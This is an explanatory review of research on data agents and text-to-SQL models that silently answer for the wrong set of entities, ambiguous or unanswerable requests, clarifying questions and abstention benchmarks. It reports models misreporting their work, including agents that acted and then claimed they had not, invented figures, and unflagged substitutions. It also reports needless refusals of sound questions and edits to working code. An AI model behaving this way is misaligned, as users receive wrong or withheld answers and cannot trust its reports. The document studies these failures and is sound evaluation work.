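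Role confusion is only partly a set error. The query compares job titles, as requested, but counts postings for each title. The answer would be right if the agent ranked the same titles by required qualifications. Role confusion also accounts for only about 21 of the 236 requests, or 9%.

The 65% figure also needs care. The researchers judged the failures by hand and report no measure of agreement between independent judges. Some verdicts are debatable, such as counting it as a failure when the agent defines an "unusually large" withdrawal as one above 10,000. The researchers suggest a cutoff of two standard deviations above the average instead, but both cutoffs are conventions, and a bank might prefer another. Many of the requests contain words like "unusual" or "severe" that have no single correct translation, so the rate for plainer requests could be much lower. The researchers also examined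 the queries and results rather than what the agent told its user, so the study doesn't show how many of the substitutions were silent.

The result held up on requests that the researchers had not written. They found failures in 19 of 31 financial questions from the BIRD test set (61%), and in 88 of 130 questions that BIRD's makers had labeled challenging (68%). But the study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the newest systems fail.

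### Is the meaning missing from the data?

Mahmud and Kandogan attribute the failures mainly to information the agent lacked about what the data means. A schema may list a column called "region" without recording whose region it is, and no column defines a reportable transaction. If they are right, giving the agent this information should prevent many errors.

Defining a company's terms for the model makes its answers more accurate. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, put 100 questions about a retail database to three models, first with the schema alone and then with a short document explaining the company's terms. Such documents can specify, for example, whether "region" refers to the customer or the store. Accuracy rose from between 45.5% and 50.5% to about 68% for all three models, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong.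 Rumiantsau and Fokeev both work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, so they have an interest in the result.

Kanchinadam and colleagues tested the explanation another way, by comparing each model's answers across their schemas. The schemas all held the same data, so a model that understood the question should have given the same answer each time. On the social-media questions, Gemini's answers agreed across 82% of schema pairs and DeepSeek's across only 34%. In a second experiment with retail data, they gave the models a description of the things in the database and how they were related, and disagreement fell to roughly 10%. A model can still make the same mistake under every schema, but the improvement suggests that much of the inconsistency came from missing information.

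Agents also make errors when the information they need is available to them. The region codes in Roig's tasks were in the data, and the models could have listed them. Granite answered one database question correctly in 13 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the instructions told it to examine the schema first. The OGDA experiments by Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An ordinary agent scored 56.4% on their main test. Letting it consult a description of what the columns meant and how the files were related raised the score to 60.9%. Most of the gain came when the system also blocked access to each file until the agent had read the relevant description, which raised the score to 73%.

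### Does the model repeat one misreading?

If a model misreads a request the same way every time, its errors will follow a pattern instead of varying at random. The best evidence concerns software repair, not data analysis. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran each of four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but for 19 bugs all five fixes failed the project's tests. This happened with 33 bugs for Llama 4 Maverick, seven for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

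In one bug Mehta describes, a program converted data to another type when no one had requested it. The right fix was to delete the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept it and worked on a warning about future changes. Mehta describes the five wrong fixes as nearly identical, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

The measurements support a somewhat weaker claim. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in code between wrong fixes for the same bug averaged 0.36 to 0.67, depending on the model, compared with 0.10 or less for fixes to unrelated bugs. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same file and use the same names, so some of that similarity would appear even if the model had misread the bug differently each time. Mehta also found that wrong fixes were less alike for bugs where a model submitted something in only some of its runs.

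In data analysis, the confusion of order IDs with order amounts looks like a shared misreading, since it recurred across runs and in two different models. Other errors don't fit this explanation. Kanchinadam and colleagues asked DeepSeek, under two schemas, which subscribers follow a creator who owns more than one channel. It answered correctly under one schema, but under the other it included subscribers who follow several creators with one channel each. The question and the structure of the relevant tables were the same both times, so this was not a fixed misreading.

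### Does the model prefer acting to stopping?

Mehta gave agents the original bug reports for code that had already been repaired, so the correct response was to change nothing. All four models edited the working code in 60% to 90% of their runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code unchanged in 40% of runs. The test covered only ten bugs, and a report that something is broken would also mislead some human programmers. A data request can create similar pressure. A manager who asks about customers in the South implies that the company has some, and an agent that finds none listed under "South" may look for the closest match.

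Simple prompts barely changed GPT-5's success rate on the original bugs, which was 44.4% without them. Asking the model to explain its understanding of the bug before editing gave a rate of 46.0%, and asking it to write a test first gave 44.0%. Neither prompt included permission to do nothing.

An instruction that gives this permission can work much better. Some of Roig's tasks asked about companies that were not in the database. The expected answer was zero, but DeepSeek sometimes used a company with a similar name. When Roig added a hint to examine the schema first and to answer zero if the company was missing, DeepSeek's average success rate rose from 53% to 88%. Examining the schema may account for part of the improvement, but the errors involving missing companies almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint had not mentioned.

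## Does a model say so when the request could mean more than one set?

Some requests could refer to more than one set. A clinic manager who asks for the average result of a blood test may want each test or each patient to count once. A question about schools in Fresno, California, may concern the city or the county. When the wording and the data both fit more than one reading, the agent can't work out which set the user meant, but it can tell the user which reading it used and that there was another. Several tests from 2026 found that models often answer for one reading without mentioning a second one that they could have computed.

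### Three versions of one request

When a model returns only one reading, it may be unable to compute the other, or it may compute both but report only one. SpecBridge, a test that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, separates these causes. It consists of 204 groups of three requests, each group about a single database. In each group, one request is ambiguous and the other two each specify one of the readings, with the wording otherwise unchanged.

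One group of requests uses the records of a student club. The open request asks how many attendees the club's events had, broken down by event status. One specific request asks for the number of attendance entries, and the other asks for the number of different members who attended. The first count is 297 and the second is 30, because members went to many events. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only 297 for the open one, an inability to count members can't explain why it left out the second count.

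A program generated the underlying queries for 12 databases, and a language model worded the requests. Two authors then read the 307 groups that had passed automatic checks and kept those in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They also dropped the kinds of choice that people who write benchmark answers almost always settle the same way. Most of the remaining choices affect what the analysis counts or includes. In 61 groups the question is whether to average over individual records or larger units such as patients, and in 47 it is what to count. The rest concern cutoffs, missing values, ties and, in one case, a negation.

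The four models had each database's schema and documentation but couldn't query the data, and they answered in a single call. They were asked to state any important assumption the request didn't settle and to add SQL for any other interpretations the request supported. Few users write such instructions, so the models probably do worse in ordinary use than they did here.

### What the models reported

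When a request specified the reading, the four models computed it correctly 80% to 98% of the time. Among the groups where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. In 72% to 94% of the groups where a model missed a reading on the open request, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it alone.

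A model that gives only one reading can still say that the request was open to others. The models said the request was open in 38% to 70% of all groups. Some of the remaining answers may still have stated which reading they used, which is enough for a careful user to notice a wrong set. When a model did state its reading, the statement matched its SQL at least 99% of the time.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling the choice open when the request's wording had settled it. No model did so more than once in 204 responses to specific requests. A few responses raised alternatives on other points that the test didn't cover.

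Four of the published examples show how the choice of set affects the answer:

| Open request | Possible sets | A result that changes | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees by event status | Attendance entries, or members | 297 or 30 | Sonnet gave both, the others gave one silently |
| Drivers' qualifying entries compared with the average driver | Drivers who ever qualified, or all drivers | 4.1 or 22.6 times the average | Haiku gave one silently, the others gave both |
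| Average antibody levels by patients' sex | Examinations, or patients | 3.28 or 3.33 | All four gave one silently |
| Average award points by country of death | With or without players whose country is blank | 8 or 7 rows | Three named the choice but gave one reading; Sol could not compute both |

The antibody example most closely resembles using laboratory records in place of patients. The two results are less than 2% apart, so a user would have no reason to suspect that a model had used examinations instead of patients. All four models could compute both averages, but none mentioned that there was a choice.

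The models were less likely to report a choice of counting unit than most other choices. Sonnet returned both readings in 68% of the groups about averaging, 43% of those about what to count, and only one of the 22 about ties. Xu and colleagues point out that these choices are hidden in the SQL. If a user asks for "the number of attendees", whether the query counts entries or members depends on whether it contains the word DISTINCT.

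Even when a model named the choice and could compute both readings, it left out one of the two results in 10% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The user then knows a second number exists but has to ask for it.

Running the request again does not reliably reveal the missing reading. On 55 of the groups, Xu and colleagues asked each model five times for SQL without an explanation. Each model's five answers together contained both readings in at most 14 groups. A single response from Sonnet with the usual instructions contained both in 34.

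The researchers designed these requests to be open, so the percentages don't show how often users' questions are open in practice. The models also wrote only one query per request, and a data agent that explores the data first might notice more of the open requests.

### Banks, branches or both

SpecBridge's choices mostly concern how to count or average things whose category is clear. An older test, *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), includes questions that are closer to choosing the category itself, as when an analyst has to decide what "neighborhood" means. *AMBROSIA* uses the term "vagueness" for questions where it is uncertain which set of entities the user means. In its example, a question about banking institutions could refer to banks, branches or both.

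Saparina and Lapata wanted these questions to sound natural. If a database had one table for banks and another for branches, for example, they merged the two into a single table called "Banking Institution" before showing the database to the question writers. The writers asked about banking institutions because that was the only category they saw. The researchers then restored the two original tables, which made the questions ambiguous without the writers intending it.

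AMBROSIA also includes questions with ambiguous grammar, which can change the set just as much. A request to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could mean horror films of any budget plus thrillers with a $20 million budget, or only films in either genre with that budget.

In 2024, the best model tested, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the valid readings of ambiguous questions but answered 66% of unambiguous questions correctly. Those figures are now mainly historical. Xu and colleagues gave the four newer models 120 of the ambiguous questions and checked whether each model could compute the readings it missed. On the 40 vague questions, the models could compute 48% to 56% of the readings they had missed.

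That is a lower share than in SpecBridge. For questions about categories, the models got roughly half of the missing readings wrong even when the request was explicit, so better reporting alone wouldn't supply them. This split is approximate because there were only 40 vague questions per model. But across all the AMBROSIA questions, even when a model had answered every unambiguous version correctly, it returned all the readings for only 12% to 28% of the ambiguous ones.

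AMBROSIA's data always includes both categories, so a model that chooses branches over banks could have used the other table. An agent that uses ZIP codes instead of neighborhoods, however, may have no neighborhood data.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss this

BIRD and Spider, a similar collection of test questions, have one reference query per question. The scoring program runs the model's query and the reference query and checks whether the results match. If a question has two valid readings, a model gets full marks for guessing the reference reading, even if it never mentions the other, and no marks for guessing the other reading, even if it explains its choice.

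To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues looked for questions in BIRD's development set, the part that researchers use for testing, where a different reading would change the answer. They found 156, about one in ten of all the questions in that set. They put 137 questions about ties, counting and joins to the four models, and two authors confirmed that 79 of them really had a second valid reading. The models gave 316 answers to those 79 questions:

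- 80 matched BIRD's reference, an accuracy of 25%.
- 99 matched the other reading, which BIRD counts as wrong.
- Accepting both groups gives 179 correct answers, or 57%.

The 79 questions included only those where the choice of reading mattered, so a model's score on the whole of BIRD would rise by much less. All four models gave the other reading on 17 of them. One asks who the tallest superhero is, and BIRD's answer names one hero although two share the greatest height.

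The reference reading also depends on who wrote the question. For open questions that count things across joined tables, BIRD's references usually count rows, as in the account example, where the count was off by a factor of about 41. In 39 such questions from three older datasets included in Spider, the references never count rows. A model that habitually counts rows would therefore gain points on BIRD but lose them on Spider.

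A row count may not be a valid reading at all. Xu and colleagues treat counting rows and counting distinct things as two interpretations of an open question. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, treat many such row counts as mistakes. Their team of SQL experts checked about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set and corrected the reference query in 52% of them. One question asks how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. The original query counted tweets, and the experts changed it to count users.

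For that question, Zhu and Choi have the stronger case, because "how many of them" refers to users. If the same is true of some of the 79 questions, the models' "other" readings were correct, not just defensible, and the benchmark's answer had the wrong set. "Attendees" in the student club is a better example of an ambiguous request, since organizers report attendance both ways.

Errors in the answer key can also teach models to use the wrong set. Zhu and Choi trained one model on uncorrected BIRD data and tested it on 30 problems that required counting distinct things. The model used DISTINCT correctly in five of them.

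### Fresno the city and Fresno the county

Ambiguous requests make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models get better at SQL. Zhu and Choi trained a version of the Kimi K2.6 model on their corrected data. On two corrected versions of the same 498 BIRD questions, it matched the accuracy reported for human experts, about 93%. They then examined the most common wrong query for each question the model had failed, which gave 64 cases. In 44 of them (69%), they judged that the question was ambiguous and the model had chosen a valid reading that differed from the reference.

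In nine of the 44, the question didn't determine which entity, column or value it referred to. One asks about "Fresno schools", and the database has separate columns for county and city, as with the Riverside question. The reference selects schools in Fresno County, while the model selected schools in the city of Fresno. Another asks for the driver with the most points, and the database has two columns called "points", one for single races and one for running totals over a season. The choice of column changes what the query measures about each driver, but not which drivers it compares.

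Another 15 cases were about which things to aggregate or filter. For example, "single-bonded molecules" could mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules with only single bonds. The remaining 20 were about the form of the output, such as whether to give a ratio or a percentage.

The audit has limits as a count of set errors. Questions that failed in both versions of the benchmark are counted twice, so the 64 cases come from 43 questions, and the nine cases may come from fewer than nine. Two of the authors classified the failures, and calling a failure ambiguous makes their own model look better. The audit covered queries but not explanations, so it doesn't show whether a user would have learned that "Fresno" meant the city. It does show that a model with human-level accuracy on this benchmark still receives questions that could mean more than one set.

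### Two columns with meaningless names

The tests so far involve single queries. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole data-science projects, in which they had to examine a dataset, write code, train a statistical model and submit its predictions. In 51 of the tasks, the researchers hid which column the agent was supposed to predict.

In one original task, the agent had to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour, in a column called "count". For the altered version, the researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a false alternative called "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value". The false column contained the same values as the real one, reordered so that they were linked to other features of the data. The researchers adjusted it so that it was usually about as easy to predict as the real one. In 20 of the 51 tasks, the real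 column was val_2 instead.

Five agents, running on models somewhat older than those in SpecBridge, predicted something other than the intended column in 39% to 63% of runs. Choosing at random between the two columns would be wrong half the time. Stoisser and colleagues also tried to identify the intended column with statistical rules and with language models. These methods were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was reliably better than chance, which confirmed that the choice was close to a guess. An agent could also do worse than chance by predicting a target that was neither column. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash assumed that the two columns were casual and registered riders, added them together and predicted the sum.

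The agents rarely told the user that they had assumed val_1 was the target, though nothing prevented them from saying so and asking to be corrected if it wasn't. GPT-5.4 included a flag of this kind in 4% of its final answers, and the other four agents never did.

In many runs, the agent noticed the ambiguity. The record of Gemini 3 Flash's work explicitly mentions it in 64% of runs, but none of the model's final answers invited a correction. Claude Haiku 4.5's record mentions it in only 2% of runs, so that model more often stayed silent because it had not recognized that there was a choice.

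The 4% figure uses a strict definition of disclosure. Between 12% and 75% of final answers, depending on the agent, named the chosen column without presenting it as an assumption, which could still let a user who knows the data catch the error. The other answers, from 25% for Gemini 3 Flash to 88% for Haiku, didn't mention any assumption.

Ambig-DS also doesn't directly test whether an agent chooses the wrong entity set. The agent trains on the same rows whichever column it picks, so a wrong choice gives it the wrong quantity for the right entities. The test is still relevant to disclosure, because an agent that doesn't mention choosing between two meaningless column names may also not mention choosing between two customer tables.

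### Letting the agent ask one question

Stoisser and colleagues repeated the tasks, this time letting the agent ask a single question of up to 50 words after looking at the data but before training anything. Another language model, which knew the intended column, gave a truthful answer to exactly what the agent had asked.

This prevented most of the errors. The share of runs with the wrong target fell from 43% to 2% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 59% to 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash's score had dropped from 0.937 to 0.692 when the target was hidden, and it returned to 0.937 after one question.

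The benefit could be smaller in practice, because real users may be away from their desks or may not know the answer. It could also be larger if the agent is allowed to ask a follow-up question. The agent also has to ask about the right thing. If it asked how to split the data, the reply answered only that and did not reveal the target.

Deciding when to ask is the harder problem. The researchers compared two versions of the agent's instructions. The permissive version allowed the agent to ask one question or none. The strict version allowed a question only if the request and the data didn't settle the task, and included a warning about a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each agent received both the altered tasks and the original ones, in which the target was clear.

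| Agent | Permissive: asked when unclear | Permissive: asked when clear | Strict: asked when unclear | Strict: asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 88% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 98% | 51% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |

Under the permissive instructions, most agents asked questions almost regardless of the task. On the clear tasks, 88% of Haiku's runs included a question about the user's preferences, such as how to present the result. Under the strict instructions, both Gemini agents did very well, but GPT-5.4 asked no questions on two-thirds of the unclear tasks.

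If 20 of every 100 tasks were unclear, GPT-5.4 with permissive instructions would ask roughly 19 useful questions and 52 unnecessary ones. A user who gets that many unnecessary questions may start answering without reading them. With strict instructions, it would ask roughly three unnecessary questions but start work on about 13 unclear tasks without asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro with strict instructions would ask roughly 19 useful questions and no unnecessary ones.

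That success didn't fully carry over to another kind of ambiguity. In 61 further tasks, Stoisser and colleagues made the target clear but removed the description of how they would score the predictions. Under strict instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 70% of these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash in 16%, and GPT-5.4 in none. So a developer who tunes an agent's instructions until it asks about unclear columns can't assume it will also ask about unclear sets.

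### Answering every reading

Instead of asking, a system can compute each reading and show the results together. Xu and colleagues built a method called Decide-Then-Answer, which works as follows:

1. One call to the model lists the readings of the request, and writes each one out as a complete request.
2. If there is only one reading, a second call answers it.
3. If there are several, the model answers each in a separate call, up to a limit of four.
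4. The system runs all the queries, drops any that fail, and merges identical results.
5. The user sees one answer, with the others listed as alternatives.

For the student club, the user would see two results side by side, 297 attendance entries and 30 members. If every member had attended exactly one event, the results would be the same and the system would show a single number.

Xu and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One returns a single answer and states the reading it used, which is how they describe commercial assistants such as Snowflake's Cortex Analyst when those do answer. The other uses a single prompt that lets the model give several answers. The table shows how many open requests received every reading:

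| Method | SpecBridge, of 111 (Sonnet / Sol) | AMBROSIA, of 90 (Sonnet / Sol) | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0 / 0 | 9 / 8 | 1 |
| One prompt, several answers | 64 / 47 | 26 / 18 | 1 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 78 / 62 | 32 / 37 | 2.5 to 3.1 |

Much of the improvement on SpecBridge comes from letting the model give more than one answer. Making the decision a separate step adds another 14 or 15 requests out of 111. The separate step also helps on clear requests, because the model adds fewer unwanted alternatives. With this step, the queries the model returned for clear requests were about as accurate overall as those from the single-answer approach.

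The method still missed at least one reading in well over half of the AMBROSIA questions. A user who sees two alternatives might reasonably assume there are no others, so an incomplete list could also mislead them.

### What each remedy costs the user

A clarifying question always requires another turn from the user, while showing every reading requires one only if the intended answer is missing. Xu and colleagues simulated users who had one reading in mind and spoke up if they didn't see it. On a set of AMBROSIA questions, one in five of which were ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked for clarification. It also needed 15 fewer than the single-answer approach, because fewer users had to ask again.

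Only 20 of those 100 requests were ambiguous, and a question could add at most one turn per request, so at least 15 of the 35 saved turns must have come from clear requests that the system had wrongly flagged as ambiguous. An unnecessary extra result is less disruptive than an unnecessary question, because the user can ignore the result, while a question stops the work until someone replies.

The simulated users always recognized the answer they wanted. A real manager shown 297 and 30 might pick the more impressive number or not understand the difference. The researchers also imitated the commercial products from their documentation instead of running them, so the comparison evaluates the approaches, not the products themselves.

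Computing every reading also takes a lot of time when each run is slow or the request is ambiguous in several ways. A one-second query can easily run twice, but the agents in Ambig-DS had up to two hours for each hidden-column task, and a second reading could double that. A request that leaves three independent choices open, with two options each, has eight possible answers. SpecBridge tested only one choice at a time. For long jobs or long lists of readings, asking one well-chosen question will probably take less of the user's time.

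A related proposal comes from Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, who limit their system to five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. Their system gives each answer next to a sentence explaining the reading behind it, and they trained a small model to do this with two different rewards:

- For an ambiguous request, reward = valid readings found / all valid readings
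- For a clear request, reward = correct answers given / all answers given

The model earns a reward of 1/2 if it gives only one of the two readings of an ambiguous request, or if it adds an unnecessary alternative to the one correct answer to a clear request. It therefore can't earn the full reward by always giving one answer or by always giving several. The trained model found more of the valid answers than the methods it was compared with. Training required only examples with several accepted answers, not written-out readings or clarifying questions.

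### After the user chooses

Once the user has picked a reading, many systems apply it by rewriting the conversation as a new, self-contained question, which can lose part of the original request. Xu and colleagues compared this with leaving the request unchanged and adding one clause, such as "count each member once". With the added clause, the models computed 80.7% of the readings correctly. With two ways of rewriting the request, they scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower.

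The rewritten requests usually preserved the user's choice. When a rewrite made the answer wrong, it had dropped that choice in only 12% of cases. The others had lost something else, most often a formula, an output column or a join between tables. A user could therefore choose between entries and members and still get a figure for the wrong set, because the rewrite had dropped the condition specifying which events to include.

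## What does a model do when the requested set is not in the data?

A university database might have a table of teachers and a table of courses but no record of who teaches what. If a user asks for the professors of a particular course, no query can identify them. But a model could match the department columns in the two tables and return every teacher in the course's department. That query would run and produce a plausible list.

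This database is the running example in *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a test that separates ambiguous questions from unanswerable ones. A question is ambiguous if it has two or more valid queries and unanswerable if it has none, counting queries that always return the same result as one. An unanswerable question has no correct reading for the agent to choose or ask about, so the agent should abstain or offer a proxy labelled as such.

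### Whatever geography was available

*GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) describes this substitution most directly. It tested seven models on 202 one-sentence map-analysis tasks, such as finding how many people live within a kilometer of a railway in Bangladesh. The models had 23 tools and a fixed collection of 50 datasets. For 98 of the tasks, the tools or the data were insufficient, and the correct response was to call a special tool that rejected the task.

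Krechetova and Kochedykov report that models used "whatever geography was available" when they should have rejected the task. The instructions had told the models to treat data as unavailable if it covered only part of the requested area. Models also changed some tasks into ones they could solve. In other cases they kept figures for whole continents when the task called only for countries. Adding up such a table would count each country twice, once by itself and once within its continent.

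The study doesn't count errors by type, so it shows that the behavior occurs but not how often. It also compares each model's sequence of tool calls with a reference solution and ignores the final message. Some models may have told the user that the map was incomplete, and the study would not have recorded this.

Other errors involved countries that were in the data but belonged to a group whose members the model had to recall from memory. The models did well with long-established groups but missed recent changes, such as the expansion of BRICS in January 2024, when Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. An agent using the old list would leave out four of the nine members, and the analysis would still run without an error because the other five all have data. The models also had trouble with groups that have no agreed membership,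 such as the "Upper Nile" countries. A request for such a group can be read in more than one way, so the agent should state which countries it included.

Krechetova and Kochedykov found that models that were better at rejecting unsolvable tasks were generally worse at solving the solvable ones. In their results, which are now dated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 37% of the unsolvable tasks and solved 53% of the solvable ones, while o3-mini rejected 76% and solved 21%.

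### A word the data source doesn't recognize

Sometimes the requested set is in the data, but the agent can't find it because the source uses a different word. *SilentProbe*, published in September 2026, includes a commercial service for finding people by department. The service accepts eighteen department terms, but its description gives only one example, "executive". "Engineering" and "finance" are not among the eighteen, so a search for either returns zero rows and no error, as if no such people existed.

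Of 192 complete tasks run on live services, 94 ended with zero rows. In 11 of the 94, the agent tried another value before answering, but none of these attempts found any records. One agent went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it", for information technology. Another removed the department filter and got 42,619,384 rows. If it had reported that number, it would have answered a question about one department with a count of people in all departments.

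Most of the 94 answers that followed an empty result were hedged, but 26 (28%) stated without qualification that there was nothing to find, and some were just "0". Invented figures appeared in 12%, including an estimate from the model's memory of 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies. A hedge is better than either of these, but the user must still work out what went wrong with less information than the agent had.

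A case involving used cars comes closer to silent substitution. Another service's description lists vehicle condition as "used or new". When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible listings. That set was too broad because it could include uncertified cars. The service also accepted the code "cpo", which would have returned the right set, but the description didn't mention it. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade. Because they counted searches rather than final answers in this case, the result doesn't show whether the models would have told the user about the change.

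The service can also change the set by ignoring a filter without reporting an error. In a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, writing the range as "51,200" returned 28,417 people. Writing it as "51-200" returned 160,884, more than five times as many and the same number as a search with no size limit.

Giving the models a complete, machine-readable list of accepted values nearly eliminated these failures. For the department field, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers have an interest in this remedy because they are affiliated with Monid, which provides access to the services and whose software enforces such lists.

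### Pairing each task with an answerable twin

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions. To prevent this, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks for agents that send email, edit files and make bookings in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%.

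The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%. They got there in different ways:

| | Tasks it should complete | Tasks it should decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

The average model therefore failed 19.4% of the tasks it should have completed. This is an upper limit on its false alarm rate, because some failures came from difficulty with multi-step work rather than unnecessary caution.

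Most of the eight scenarios in the test have little to do with entity sets. The closest to a missing set is probably the one in which the agent lacks a tool it needs. This scenario was the easiest, with an average of 67% of pairs correct. The hardest was conflicting evidence, at 28%. In one such task, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law. The file's metadata gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent can easily summarize the file, but it has to notice that this may not be the document the user meant.

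Liu and colleagues also found that, in tasks the agents should have declined, the agent held back and explained why in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% it took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse, and in 19.7% it carried on as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6% it acted and then claimed that it had not. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output, so missing the evidence was often not the cause.

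### Newer models on questions without an answer

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. It used 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, altering either the question or the description of the database so that the question no longer had a well-founded answer. Sixteen models received both the altered and the original questions under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for SQL, the second added that the question might contain errors, and the third said it was flawed. A model could always leave the query blank and explain why.

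| Instructions | Model | Noticed the flaw | Didn't accept a sound question as valid | Wrote no query for a sound question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | not asked | 1.6% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | not asked | 0.0% |
| May contain errors | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.7% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Is flawed | Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | 42.2% | 21.2% |
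| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 67.8% | 64.8% |

Opus 5.5 did best of the 16 models when given no warning, but it still missed just over half of the flaws. Among older versions, Opus 4.6 detected 28% and GPT-5.4 detected 26%.

If 10 of every 100 questions had no good answer, GPT-6.1 Sol would detect about four of them without a warning and write a query for all 90 sound questions. With the mild warning, it would detect seven and write no query for four of the sound questions. With the strong warning, it would detect nine but write no query for 58 of the sound questions.

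The strong warning tests suggestibility more than it represents a realistic setting, because it is false for every original question. It also tells the model to explain the problem and doesn't request a query, so the instructions may account for some of the missing queries. The share of sound questions that the model rejected as invalid is better evidence that it treated the warning as true.

A model can also raise a false alarm because it has seen too little of the data. Opus 5.5 declined to write a query for an original question about when "Roma" hosted the Olympic Games, on the grounds that Roma wasn't in the city table. It had seen only a few sample rows, and a query would have shown whether Roma was in the table.

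### Which gaps are hardest to recognize

The 1,800 altered questions include 400 that are ambiguous or unclear, which models rarely notice, so the overall rates may understate how well they recognize missing data. Lin and colleagues give separate results for each type of flaw, averaged over all 16 models with the mild warning:

| What is missing | Example | Flaws noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A column the question asks for | An actor's email address | 92% |
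| Facts from outside the database | Which films had Oscar nominations | 86% |
| A definition of the concept | "Impactful" reviews | 76% |
| Part of the database description | The link between a comic-book character and their powers | 59% |
| Nothing, but the wording is ambiguous | The product with the "highest sales" | 24% |

The fourth row is closest to the case where the requested set isn't in the data. The researchers took ordinary questions and hid some of the tables, columns or links needed to answer them. The gap is probably harder to notice because nothing in the question is unusual and the remaining tables may contain something similar to what was hidden.

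The ABISS results suggest the same thing. Sullutrone and colleagues had eight open models hold conversations with simulated users, using 7,145 questions about 22 databases. When a question was unanswerable, the model had to explain what was missing. The hardest task for the models was recognizing a missing link between tables, as in the question about professors and courses. Each word in that question matches a table, so a check that looks up words one at a time finds no problem.

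On the BIRD databases, the models explained gaps correctly 67.5% of the time when they had to classify the gap themselves and 87.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the classification. The improvement was especially large for missing links. ABISS doesn't include Claude or the commercial GPT models, and it doesn't separately measure false alarms on answerable questions.

Deciding which questions are unanswerable was difficult. Sullutrone and colleagues had three large models try to answer each candidate question and discarded it if any of them produced a query that the panel judged correct. This removed about 40% of the candidates that reached that stage. Many of those questions probably did have an answer, but the panel may also have accepted some queries that used a convincing substitute. If so, the test lost some of the questions most likely to cause a silent substitution.

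Models that fail to recognize a gap usually fill it. Lin and colleagues had two models classify 8,000 failures, and in 73% of cases both agreed that the response had introduced something the question and data didn't support, such as an invented threshold, a proxy or a different entity. For undefined concepts, the share was 89%. These are shares of failures, not of all answers, and they don't show how many additions changed the entity set.

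### Is a proxy better than a refusal?

These tests mostly reward a model for stopping, but an approximate answer can be more useful than none. One question in PremiseSQL asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The database lists the patient's allergies but not their severity, and three models responded differently:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** counted allergies whose description contained "serious" or "severe", and treated the question as answerable.
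- **GPT-5.4** explained that the database had no severity field and counted all the allergies as the closest available figure.
- **ChatGLM-5.1** explained that the number couldn't be determined and wrote no query.

Sonnet's method is the most dangerous because it would return zero if no one had typed either word into the descriptions, even for a patient with a life-threatening allergy. If the list is complete, GPT-5.4's figure is an upper limit, so a nurse who sees a count of two knows that at most two allergies are serious and can look them up. GPT-5.4 gets credit for noticing the flaw, but neither model gets credit for deciding to write a query. Similarly, GeoBenchX counts a map of most of the requested countries as a failure, even if the model names the missing ones.

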